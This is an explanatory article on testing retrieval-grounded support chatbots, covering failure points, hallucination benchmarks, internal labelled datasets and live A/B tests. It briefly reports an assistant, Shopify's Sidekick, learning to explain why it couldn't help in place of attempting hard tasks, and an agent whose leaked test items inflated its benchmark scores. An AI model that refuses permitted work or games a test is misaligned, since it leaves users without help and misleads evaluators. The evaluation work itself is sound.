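# Testing retrieval-grounded chatbots with in-house hallucination data and live A/B tests

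## How retrieval-grounded assistants work and fail

A retrieval-grounded assistant is a chatbot that searches a knowledge base of documents and records for each question and is instructed to answer from what it finds. This technique is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Companies adopted it because a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, learns from a fixed body of text that soon goes out of date, so it has little information for answering a customer's question about one firm's refund rules. In customer support, the setting with the most published detail, the knowledge base consists mainly of help-centre articles, internal rules and the customer's own account records.

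Several companies now measure how often their retrieval-grounded assistants make things up by using their own collections of real questions and answers, labelled for unsupported statements. They use randomized tests on live traffic to measure how often the assistants solve customers' problems. The failures each method can catch depend on how the assistant produces an answer and where that process breaks.

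### From question to reply

When a customer asks how to reset a forgotten password, the assistant searches documents that were prepared in advance. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes the preparation. Software cuts each document into chunks, an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector (a list of numbers that represents its meaning), and a database stores each chunk with its vector. When the question comes in, a language model rewrites it as a search query, adding context from earlier messages. The system computes a vector for the query and fetches the chunks with the closest vectors. A re-ranking step then tries to move the chunk with the answer near the top, and the language model receives the best chunks along with the question and writes the answer.

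Commercial products add steps before retrieval and after drafting. *The Fin AI Engine* describes these steps in Fin, the support assistant from Intercom (since renamed Fin). Before searching, Fin filters out requests it should not handle and looks for an answer the business has already written. After drafting a reply, it checks the draft against the question and the retrieved content. It then either sends the reply to the customer or passes the conversation to a human.

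The order of steps need not be fixed. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi et al., 2026) describes an agent that T-Tech built to answer questions about a bank's referral programme. The model decides when to search, and it uses plain keyword matching instead of vectors. It can also look up the customer's applications and bonuses. Each turn ends in an answer, a clarifying question, a handoff to a human operator, or an exit if the customer has changed the subject. The agent should hand over when the case needs powers it lacks, the customer asks for a person, or a dispute remains unresolved.

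The password question comes from Fin's *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025), which shows the last step going wrong. The help content says a six-digit code arrives by email, but the draft said it would come by SMS and advised the customer on what to do if the SMS didn't arrive. A second prompt, which checks every sentence against the sources, flagged both statements. The system returned the flagged statements to the writing model, which corrected SMS to email in the next draft. Fin tested this loop on 148 known errors, with at most three rounds for each. It removed the error in 75% of cases and sent 19% to a human, mostly because the knowledge base held no answer. In the other 6%, the model reworded the error and the checker missed it.

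### Where the path breaks

The error in the SMS draft occurred during writing, since the model had the correct passage. The same wrong sentence could reach a customer for other reasons, each requiring a different fix.

The knowledge base may be at fault. T-Tech checked 8,680 factual claims from its human operators' past replies against the documents and records available to the agent, and found full support for only 74.8%. About half of the rest concerned customer records that were missing or incomplete. Most of the others were general rules or service procedures that were not written down anywhere the agent could find them.

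Documents can also contradict each other, usually because someone revises one policy and leaves a related one unchanged. In *CLASH*, which presents a method for finding such conflicts, As Sami, Tang and colleagues (2026) report five genuine ones, three in a university's staff regulations and two in the US Defense Department's civilian personnel policies. People will rarely find these conflicts by reading alone, because 1,755 clauses make more than 1.5 million pairs. An assistant that retrieves from contradictory documents can give two customers opposite answers to the same question, each supported by a passage.

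Retrieval can also return stale documents. *HoH* (2025), a benchmark of outdated information, found these more dangerous than a search that returns nothing relevant, because models tended to express uncertainty when they found nothing but were misled by an old passage. Fin's product page, *AI engineered for precision, speed, and reliability*, lists a re-ranking step that moves outdated sources down.

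A complete and current knowledge base doesn't help if the search misses the passage with the answer. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user asking why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The chunk with the answer referred only to "the country", because the splitting step had separated it from the sentence with the name, so the search ranked it too low. *FACTS About Building Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Chatbots* (Akkiraju, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that vector search was also weak at matching the names of people, places and companies in NVIDIA's internal chatbots, and that adding keyword search improved the results.

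Finally, an answer can be supported by the documents and still not answer the question. In another of Leung and colleagues' examples, a user asks for the facts of a defendant's crimes, and the reply gives the verdict and the sentence, life imprisonment. Both are in the documents, but the user wanted to know what the defendant did.

Leung and colleagues traced 377 confirmed errors by hand to the earliest faulty step. They attributed 161 to search, 77 to the splitting of documents, 46 to re-ranking and the remaining 93, about a quarter, to the writing model. However, their system was deliberately untuned, and they excluded faults in the documents themselves. T-Tech's result suggests that search caused few of its agent's hallucinations. When Stoianov and colleagues replaced the agent's search results with the correct passages in 207 conversations, its hallucination rate fell only from 8.3% to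 8.2%. The T-Tech knowledge base is only twelve files, so there was probably little for search to miss. A team has to do this tracing on its own system, which requires a log of the rewritten query, the chunks retrieved, their ranking and the final prompt.

### Unsupported and false are different faults

Writers use "hallucination" in more than one sense. Barnett and colleagues use it to mean a response that looks right but is incorrect. Here, it means a statement in an answer that the evidence given to the assistant does not support, whether or not the statement is true. A reviewer who doesn't know the right answer can't judge whether a statement is true, but can still check it against the evidence.

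A chatbot's statement can be true and still count as a hallucination if the knowledge base doesn't support it. For example, one of T-Tech's operators told a customer that a status would update within 96 hours of completing a promotion's requirements. The checking software found no such rule in the knowledge base, but an editor later added it, so the rule was real. If the chatbot had said the same thing before the rule was added, it would have hallucinated, even though the customer would have been correctly informed. Most of the unsupported claims in T-Tech's logs were probably also true but missing from the knowledge base, since a manual review found operator mistakes in no more than about 5% of the examples inspected, while a quarter of claims lacked full support.

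Stale documents produce the reverse case, an answer that is supported but false. Doctors once gave beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack even when the heart still pumped normally, and later guidance withdrew or narrowed that advice. An answer taken from the old guideline is fully supported but wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. They took questions that a model answered correctly on its own, then asked them again with one outdated document. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers. In smaller open models, an instruction to follow the document roughly doubled the share of correct answers abandoned, from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. Support assistants normally run under such an instruction.

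Dates printed on the evidence helped little. But the largest Qwen model in the study switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases when the prompt specified when the old rule stopped applying. So a note in the knowledge base that a policy "ended on 1 March" may help more than a revision date, though the experiment covered general knowledge, not help-centre articles.

### When the documents contain nothing on the point

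A customer asks whether there is a fee for connecting a payroll product. The help article lists the connection as part of the Advanced plan but doesn't mention a fee. In its first draft, Fin answered that there was no additional fee. That may have been true, but the sources didn't establish it. Fin calls this a common type of error and gives another example, "we do not support integration with Product X", where the safe reply is that the assistant has no information about Product X.

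Missing evidence sometimes does justify a "no". *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) gives the condition. If the evidence doesn't mention the thing asked about, "no" is correct only when the evidence is complete for the scope it covers and that scope includes everything the question asks about. Otherwise, the answer is "unknown". For example, if a customer on the Advanced plan asks about a fee that isn't listed, a complete list of fees for all plans justifies "there is no fee", but a complete list for the Basic plan does not.

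Retrieved passages seldom meet this condition, because a search returns the few best matches and leaves the rest of the knowledge base unread. Documents also rarely record what is not the case. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions contained negative evidence. Even so, when Min and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma-4-12B with a plain prompt, the models gave an unjustified "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where "unknown" was right. These are fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. Spelling out the rule in the prompt reduced the error in all three, but it also made Haiku and Gemma more likely to answer "unknown" when the evidence justified a "no".

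Graders can make the same mistake. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, labels claims "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and uses "refuted" only when evidence contradicts the claim. Under that scheme, the claim about the SMS is "refuted" and the claim about the missing fee is "insufficient". Both count as hallucinations under the definition above, but only the first is known to be false.

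### The Air Canada ruling

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's site that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused the claim.

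In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled against the airline. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" and held the company responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. He reasoned that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not. The airline had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

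Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the case may not have involved a language model. The reasoning does not depend on whether it did. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which depends on whether a statement was untrue or misleading, whether the company took reasonable care, and whether the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. A company could probably be held liable in the same way if its assistant faithfully repeated an outdated page.

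### Support and help as separate questions

Any reply can therefore be judged on whether the evidence supports it and whether it helped the customer. The password example covers all four combinations.

| | Customer helped | Customer not helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Evidence supports the answer** | The reply gives the email steps from the help article. The customer finds the code and logs in. | The reply gives the same steps to a customer who has lost access to that mailbox. |
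| **Evidence does not support the answer** | The reply adds a tip to check the spam folder, which is in no document. The code is there. | The reply promises an SMS. The customer waits for a text that never comes. |

An assistant can hallucinate less while also becoming less likely to address the customer's need. In T-Tech's tests on stored conversations, the language model addressed the need in 89.0% of cases before any training, but a grader flagged 68.6% of its text answers for hallucination, which T-Tech defines to include breaches of its response rules. After training, the grader flagged 8.6% of text answers, and the model addressed the need in only 71.5% of cases. A company could also reduce hallucinations by having the assistant answer less often and hand over more often, and the hallucination rate alone would not reveal this.

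Offline evaluation, which scores answers on stored examples, is the usual way to study support. Stoianov and colleagues took 500 past conversations, cut each at the customer's last message, and had every candidate version produce the next step, using account data saved at the time for its look-ups. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, then checked the text against the evidence. The same cases can test any number of versions without giving a customer a bad answer. But the customer in a stored conversation cannot react to the new answer, so the method cannot show whether the problem got solved. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) use offline evaluation to screen new versions at the digital bank Nubank. A new version goes to live customers only if its scores hold steady or improve on those of the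 current one.

An A/B test addresses the second question. It randomly assigns users to two or more versions, called arms, and compares their outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference too large for chance comes from the versions. The arms have to run over the same period, as in the live comparison that *CARE* (2026) describes for customer-service agents. Otherwise, a billing fault in one week could make one version look worse. The outcome measure also has to be chosen carefully. *CARE* uses the rate of escalation to humans only as a secondary signal, since an appropriate handoff is a correct outcome. "Helped" may mean that the customer confirmed the solution (hard resolution) or merely left without asking for more (soft resolution). In T-Tech's test, the share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% under the old scripted bot to 80.8%. Customers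 who give up also close conversations, so the company also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%.

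## What public benchmarks measure and what they leave out

Before building its own tests, a company can look at public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with published scoring methods. Anyone can run two models on the same tasks and compare them. Several benchmarks now cover parts of a retrieval-grounded assistant's work, and many of the models a company might consider already have scores.

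### How the main tests work

FACTS Grounding tests only the writing step. Google DeepMind (2024) launched it with 1,719 examples, each with a document, a request about it, and an instruction to answer from the document alone. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), the documents are up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and the requests call for long answers. An answer passes if it addresses the request and the document supports every claim that needs support. Without the first condition, a model could score well by saying very little. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, give the example of a request for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter. The reply "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" is fully supported but useless, because it gives none of the reasons.

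Language models grade the answers. For the second version, in December 2025, Google kept the prompts but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro then led with 74.2%, and in March 2026 a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko listed GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%. The top score at launch was 83.6%, but it can't be compared with the later scores because the judges were different. A score of 76% also doesn't mean that one support reply in four would contain a hallucination, because the test answers are long, one unsupported claim is enough to fail, and evasive answers fail too.

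In a simpler test from Vectara, which sells retrieval software, models summarize documents and a detection model estimates how often the summaries contain unsupported material. By August 2025 the best models had rates of 0.6–0.9%, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Hallucination Leaderboard*, a copy of the project's page. Vectara has since introduced a harder dataset, expanding it from 1,000 articles to over 7,700, with longer and more complex texts, according to Plushcap's summary, *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*. The company also found limits in its detection method. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* presents a second leaderboard, in which an LLM judge uses human-labelled examples of hallucination to grade question answering as well as summaries.

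Other benchmarks use labelled answers to test software that detects hallucinations. HaluEval, for instance, has 10,000 supported and 10,000 unsupported examples. A detector reads each one and predicts its label.

Meta's CRAG benchmark also covers search. *Towards Reliable Agents* (Wang, Harjono and Lawrence, 2025) describes its three tasks: summarizing retrieved web pages, combining web pages with a database of linked facts, and carrying out the whole process from question to answer.

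*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to a support desk. It is set in an invented bank with 698 documents on its products and internal procedures. A language model plays the customer, following rules on what to ask for and when to reveal a new fact. The agent under test has to search the documents, talk to the customer and change records in the bank's database. It can't use some tools until it finds the document that mentions them. It passes a task only if the database ends up in the right state.

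In one of the 97 tasks, a customer asks to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects limit increases while a dispute is pending, so the agent has to resolve the dispute first. Many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

The best agent passed 25.5% of tasks in March 2026. When Shi and colleagues gave the models every document they needed, the best score rose only to 39.7%, so the models had trouble applying the policies as well as finding the documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from the company behind the benchmark, reports 37.4% for GPT-5.5. By the start of December 2026, Qwen3.8 Max led the *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, run by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, with 51.3%.

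These figures are averages over single attempts. Shi and colleagues also measured how often an agent passed the same task in all four attempts, and the best result was 13.4%. This number may be more useful to a support team, since many customers bring the same problem.

### Which gaps are real

No public test can contain a company's own documents, so the company needs to know how well results from other people's documents carry over to its own. Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024), in *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, checked this for hallucination detectors, using support conversations from a bank, a credit union, a telecom company and a financial software firm. A detector trained only on public data did well on all four companies' conversations, and further training on the companies' data improved its results on each.

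The rankings carried over less well. Zimmerman and colleagues compared six detectors by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of unsupported statements a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. One from Google had the lowest average on public data, 0.70, but the highest score on the bank's data, 0.96. Another had the highest score on the credit union's data, 0.97, but scored only 0.61 on the bank's. But the test sets were small. The bank's held only about 14 unsupported statements, so a few errors could change a detector's rank by several places.

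HaluEval also has no sentences with nothing to check, such as small talk or "we can look into that for you". These made up 810 of the 1,575 sentences that annotators labelled in the companies' chats. A detector trained only on factual claims may flag a polite offer of help as a hallucination.

Some benchmarks include questions that the documents can't answer, but not many. FACTS Grounding uses only requests that its documents can address. In *τ-Knowledge*, two of the 97 tasks check that the agent doesn't invent missing information. Wang, Harjono and Lawrence included false-premise questions in a benchmark they built from seven textbooks, and these questions had the lowest scores, as in earlier research.

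The same team then ran a chatbot for a computer science course at the University of British Columbia. Teaching assistants marked 86.3% of the 451 questions from 2024 as needing additional context from the knowledge base. Excluding invalid questions, they judged 66.9% of the answers helpful. Unlike the textbook benchmark, the course's knowledge base did not always contain the right passage. Wang, Harjono and Lawrence concluded that this lack of relevant material was a bigger obstacle than search quality and often led to plausible but potentially misleading answers. Companies whose help centres have little content will probably have the same problem.

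Public benchmarks are no longer limited to single questions. FACTS Grounding and summary tests still are, but *τ-Knowledge* consists of conversations in which the customer changes course midway. For instance, after the agent freezes three lost debit cards, the customer may report finding one in a jacket pocket.

Language coverage is a more serious gap. Shi and colleagues say their simulated customers lack localized and ungrammatical language, and Google breaks its grounding test down by subject and task but not by language. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) say in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* that LinkedIn can't rely on static benchmarks or fixed sets of correct answers because it supports more than 36 languages and its knowledge base keeps changing. LinkedIn grades each answer against whatever the search retrieved at the time, so nobody has to update a stored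 correct answer when a help article changes. This method will still pass an answer copied from a stale article. LinkedIn's published offline results still come from small fixed sets, such as 100 support interactions and 300 chats for judging translation between English and Chinese.

Changing content is hard to include in any benchmark because comparisons require fixed material. FACTS Grounding still uses its 2024 prompts. Wang, Harjono and Lawrence complain that CRAG and similar tests, by contrast, often draw on search engines and news, so a later run may not reproduce an earlier result.

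*τ-Knowledge* covers company rules most thoroughly. The bank's documents set out identity checks, eligibility conditions and procedures for passing a customer to a human. Sierra found that GPT-5.5 searched for the right escalation procedure when a customer grew frustrated, while weaker models carried on with their original plan. Tone doesn't count towards the score, so a curt agent passes if it leaves the database in the right state.

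None of these tests can show whether a real customer was helped. The final database state is a good proxy for that when a customer wants a card replaced, but a weaker one when the customer wants to understand a charge. The simulated customers mostly behave as designed, and human reviewers found that they made errors serious enough to spoil the task in only 4 of 194 conversations. But the simulated customers don't lose patience and leave, or come back two days later with the same problem.

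### Leakage, saturation and small differences

Once test items are public, they can end up in a model's training data or an agent's instructions, and the model then scores well because it has seen the answers. This happened with an earlier benchmark in the τ series. In December 2025, *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, withdrew all of one agent's results because the agent's file of worked examples included test items. FACTS Grounding keeps some of its items private to prevent this. Google DeepMind (2025) gave control of them to Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for machine learning competitions, which also runs the tests. *τ-Knowledge* is open, so its tasks have less protection against leaking.

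Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Vectara replaced its dataset because too many models had similar scores near the top. Leading models now routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the older τ tests for airlines, shops and telecom companies. The best score on *τ-Knowledge* doubled in nine months, so that benchmark may not distinguish the leading models for much longer.

Even on a fresh benchmark, the gaps between leading models are often too small to guide a choice. The top three models on *τ-Knowledge* in December 2026 scored 51.3%, 50.7% and 50.5%. The benchmark has 97 tasks, each worth about one percentage point, so the gap between first and third was less than one task. If the tasks are treated as a sample of all the problems a bank's customers might bring, the margin of error on a single run is about ten points either way. Comparisons between models are somewhat more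 precise because all the models attempt the same tasks, but they are not precise enough to rank these three.

FACTS Grounding has many more examples, and its 95% intervals are about ±2 points. In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) were effectively tied. The intervals don't account for mistakes by the judges. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human graders on 320 answers, and their figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge, flagged 33 of the 68 answers that people had found unsupported. GPT-5 flagged 46 of them, but it also failed 69 of the 252 answers that people had found supported. Averaging the two judges' scores helps, but a lead of one or two points could easily come from grading errors.

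An overall score can also mislead. Google's overall FACTS score averages the grounding test with tests of image questions, memory and web search. Gemini 3 Pro led that ranking with 68.8, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1. But Gemini 2.5 Pro scored five points higher on grounding, which matters most to a support team.

### Fin's retrieval study

The most detailed published comparison of general models with one tuned on a company's own data covers the search step. *Finetuning Retrieval for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes how Intercom chose a new embedding model for its support assistant. Developers often rank such models by the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), and new models appeared almost monthly, each advertised as better than the last. Intercom could not keep switching because each change meant recomputing the vectors for over 300 million documents and running a live test.

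Fin's engineers knew from experience that the top model on MTEB didn't always work best for Fin. They picked seven models that ranked highly on various benchmarks, including the one Fin already used for English, and tested them on about 3,000 real customer queries. Each query came with up to three relevant documents and ten irrelevant ones. A model succeeded on a query if it ranked every relevant document above every irrelevant one.

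They then tuned one of the seven, Snowflake Arctic 2, on examples from about two million past queries. Each example paired a query with one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Training exponentiated the five similarity scores and minimized the negative logarithm of the relevant passage's share of their sum. This pulled the query's vector towards the relevant passage's vector and away from the others.

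| Embedding model | Success on English queries | Success on queries from companies outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic 2, tuned by Intercom | 74% | 65% |
| Voyage-Large-3 | 55% | 51% |
| Stella 1.5B | 51% | not reported |
| Snowflake Arctic 2, untuned | 45% | 41% |
| BGE Large, then in use for English | 36% | not reported |

The gain is large, and most of it remained for companies whose data wasn't used in training. But the labelling may have favoured the tuned model. In the training data, a passage counted as relevant if Fin had used it in an answer and a language model had given it a high score. If the test examples were labelled the same way, as the post seems to imply, part of the gain comes from learning to match that scoring.

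Live tests don't have this weakness. In two A/B tests, one in English and one in other languages, the tuned model significantly raised the share of conversations resolved without a human. Intercom withheld the size of the improvement "for competitive reasons". It also compared the tuned model only with the system already in production. Voyage-Large-3, the best untuned model, was too hard to run at Fin's scale, so the live results don't show how much better the tuned model was than the strongest alternative.

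The study is good evidence for testing on one's own queries but weaker evidence against public rankings, because Patel doesn't give the models' MTEB ranks and readers can't tell how much they differ from the study's ranking. Public benchmarks also supplied the shortlist, which included the model Intercom later tuned.

### The case for public tests

Intercom's shortlist also shows how public benchmarks help a company choose which models to test. A popular repository lists more than 12,000 open models for comparing sentences. No company can test them all on its own data, but Intercom used public scores to narrow the field to seven with almost no effort. Teams can narrow their choice of language models the same way. A team that sees GPT-5 at 69.6% on FACTS Grounding and o3 at 36.2% can reasonably leave o3 out of its trials, because judging errors and sampling are unlikely to explain a gap that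 large.

Public tests also let outsiders check the results. When the leak in the airline benchmark was discovered, the leaderboard's maintainers withdrew the scores and explained why. A similar leak in a company's private test set might never come out, and customers would keep seeing the inflated number. Vendors also have an interest in reporting good results, and they write the test, run it and decide what to publish, often in marketing material. A buyer reading Intercom's retrieval study learns that resolutions went up but has no figure to compare with a competitor's. If two vendors both advertise a low hallucination rate, the buyer can't tell whether they counted the same thing on questions of similar difficulty, whereas a public benchmark gives both products the same tasks and the same grader.

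Public benchmarks aren't always neutral. Google built FACTS Grounding, and one of its two judges is a Google model. Vectara and Sierra sell products in the areas they test. But because the benchmarks are public, others can repeat the tests, as Artificial Analysis does with Sierra's benchmark.

A bigger limitation is that leaderboards mostly rank models, while a buyer gets a whole assistant with its own search, prompts and checks. These parts affect one another. In *τ-Knowledge*, the same embedding search found 57% of the necessary documents when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the queries, but 28% when GPT-5.2 wrote them with its reasoning turned off. A buyer would do well to ask the vendor to run its complete assistant on a public benchmark, though the results still wouldn't show how the assistant handles the buyer's own refund rules.

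Dropbox used both kinds of test for Dash, its assistant for searching workplace files. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) reports that the team began with three public datasets, each chosen for a particular difficulty. Natural Questions tests search in very long documents, MS MARCO has questions with several matching documents, and MuSiQue has questions that require combining facts from several places. The datasets gave an early indication of how well the system and its settings would work.

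The public sets didn't capture the variety of ways people phrase real questions, so Dropbox added queries from employees using Dash and questions that a language model generated from widely shared files. Dropbox now runs about 150 selected queries, including some with no answer and some not in English, automatically whenever an engineer proposes a change. Kulkarni and colleagues don't say how many faults each data source caught. They report that low-scoring answers from live use revealed problems that synthetic datasets often missed, such as failed searches in rare file formats and hallucinations in response to vague questions. Dropbox added these cases to its tests.

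## Building an internal hallucination dataset

A company that wants to test an assistant on its own material has to collect and label the cases itself. An internal hallucination dataset is a set of stored answers, each with the question, the evidence the assistant had, and a label for whether that evidence supports the answer. The results depend heavily on which cases the team collects and what it counts as one case.

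### Answers, sentences or claims

A team can label whole answers, sentences or single factual claims. Fin's checker gives each problem sentence a severity. "LOW" covers tiny extrapolations and very reasonable assumptions, and "HIGH" covers any statement the sources don't support. One "HIGH" sentence makes the whole answer "HIGH".

A claim can be smaller than a sentence. "The code arrives by SMS within five minutes" makes two claims, and the help article might support only one of them. Labeling each claim takes longer, but it shows exactly what is wrong.

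A hallucination rate depends on whether a team counts claims or whole replies. Stoianov and colleagues report that in T-Tech's check of 2,760 past operator replies, 74.8% of the claims had full support, but only 54.8% of the replies had nothing unresolved. The second figure is lower because the average reply contained about three items to check, and a single failure counted against the whole reply. Anyone comparing two companies' hallucination rates therefore has to know what each company counted. The whole reply is usually the better unit for release decisions because it is what the customer receives. A team that labels each claim can work out the reply's label from those labels, but it can't recover them from a single label on the whole reply.

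### What to store

Whether an answer is a hallucination depends on the evidence, so nobody can check a label later if the team kept only the question and answer. Each case needs the conversation so far, the retrieved passages, the version of each document, any customer records the assistant looked up, and the answer itself. Dropbox also records the retriever version, the model and a fingerprint of the prompt for each test, according to Kulkarni and colleagues. According to Gupta and colleagues, Nubank gives separate version numbers to the prompt's instructions, procedures, reply templates and tool descriptions, so a team can trace a new failure to the part that changed.

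The earlier conversation matters because customers write follow-ups like "and for the other card?" *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) tested whether a shortened reconstruction of the conversation could replace the full one. The reconstruction recovered most of the average difference in satisfaction, but the model still behaved differently in 30.8% of cases. The paper concludes that storing only the last question means measuring a different task.

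The passages retrieved for the old answer are enough to label it, but a new version of the assistant may search for something else. T-Tech's saved account data cover this case because they include all the customer's records, not only those the old version looked up. The equivalent for documents is a dated copy of the whole knowledge base.

### Where the cases come from

Every source except a random sample over-represents some kinds of conversation, and even a random sample contains few examples of a rare failure.

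| Source | What it over-represents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Customer complaints | Errors that customers notice and bother to report | Plausible errors that nobody has discovered |
| Cases flagged by an automatic checker | Errors the checker recognizes, plus its false alarms | Errors the checker can't recognize |
| Random sample of traffic | Nothing, apart from chance variation | Most rare failures |
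| Conversations handed to humans | Hard requests, missing content, upset customers | Wrong answers that ended the conversation |
| Synthetic questions | Clear, detailed questions spread across the documents | Short or vague questions, and topics with no document |
| Questions the documents can't answer | Cases where the assistant should decline or hand over | Cases where it should answer |

Users rarely give explicit feedback. In Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, they rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations, according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed conversations with Anthropic's Claude, warns that people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are a self-selected group. It treats trends within the ratings as informative but advises against comparing their levels with general traffic. Ratings can also miss hallucinations,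 because a customer who is wrongly told that a product has no fee may not discover the error until the next bill.

Collecting more cases doesn't remove this kind of bias. Kawano, Li and Parker showed this in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), using conversations in which users had scored every reply, so the true averages were known. They drew samples that were about twice as likely to include a reply the user had rejected. The bias persisted as the samples grew, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

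If hallucinated answers are *r* times as likely as others to reach a reviewer, a true hallucination rate of *p* appears in the labeled data as *rp* / (1 − *p* + *rp*). With *r* = 2, a true rate of 5% appears as about 9.5%, and labeling 20,000 answers instead of 200 does not remove this bias.

A team can oversample difficult cases if it sets and records the selection probabilities. *CARGO* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant whose hand-picked test set had only 30 items, 23 of them general policy answers. For their own evaluation, the researchers drew 400 cases from live use. They oversampled cases with weak search matches or planning failures, and reserved at least 150 of the 400 for questions about specific records.

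A team can still estimate the overall rate from such a sample by weighting each case by the inverse of its selection probability. Kawano and colleagues give the standard formula, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator:

estimated rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*y*ᵢ / *π*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of answers in the period, *y*ᵢ is 1 if labelled answer *i* contains a hallucination and 0 if it doesn't, and *π*ᵢ is the probability that the answer entered the sample. Suppose an assistant gives 10,000 answers and a checker flags 1,000 of them. Reviewers label 200 flagged answers and 200 others, both chosen at random, and find 60 hallucinations among the flagged answers and 4 among the rest. Each labelled answer represents 5 answers if it was flagged and 45 if it wasn't, so the estimated hallucination rate is (60 × 5 + 4 × 45) / 10,000, or 4.8%. The raw share in the labelled sample is 64 out of 400, or 16%. A team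 that labelled only flagged answers would miss an estimated 180 of the 480 hallucinations, because they are in answers the checker passed.

A test set drawn from conversations handed to humans has the opposite gap. T-Tech drew its test conversations from those its old bot had failed to close, and Stoianov and colleagues say this sample doesn't represent all traffic. If the old bot gave a wrong answer and the customer accepted it, the conversation never reached an operator and couldn't enter the set.

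Synthetic questions are useful before the assistant has any users, since a language model can write thousands of them from the documents. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared 1,851 synthetic questions for a university chatbot with 322 that students said they had recently needed answered. The synthetic questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. One student just wrote "Timetable?", while a synthetic question might ask what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

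The chatbot's search put the right page in its top five results for 82–90% of the synthetic questions, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions that had a source page. Always returning the five most requested pages, regardless of the question, would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, about as well as the chatbot's search did. Adding keyword matching to vector search gave better results on the synthetic questions, but on the students' questions it was no more accurate and took 2.7 seconds per query instead of 1.6. However, the students were answering a survey, and they might write longer messages to a live chatbot.

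*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (2025) is more favourable to synthetic questions. It found them suitable for tuning retrieval settings, such as the number of passages to fetch, but less reliable for choosing the language model that writes the answer. The two studies' results may differ because they tested different settings. Keyword matching depends directly on the number of words in a question, while the best number of passages may not.

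Synthetic sets also lack questions that the documents can't answer, because the model writes each question from a document. No single page answered 49% of the students' questions, which needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. A team has to collect such questions deliberately and mix them with similar ones that the documents do answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimization, and an assistant that refused everything would get full marks on a set of unanswerable questions. Shopify's *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems* reports that the model behind Sidekick, the company's assistant for merchants, learned during training to explain why it couldn't help instead of attempting difficult tasks.

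### A set of hard cases and a random sample

A team needs a fixed set of known hard cases to catch regressions, meaning errors that return after a change. Random samples are likely to miss these errors. If 1% of answers contain a hallucination, 500 random answers will include about five, and probably none will be the refund error the team fixed last month. Anthropic recommends starting with 20–50 real failures from the bug tracker and the support queue. Once the team has fixed these failures, the assistant should pass nearly all the cases, so any drop in the pass rate may mean an error has returned.

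The pass rate on hard cases doesn't measure how often customers receive hallucinations. It also falls whenever someone adds a newly discovered failure, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Estimating the hallucination rate requires a random sample of recent traffic, including the routine questions that the assistant answers correctly.

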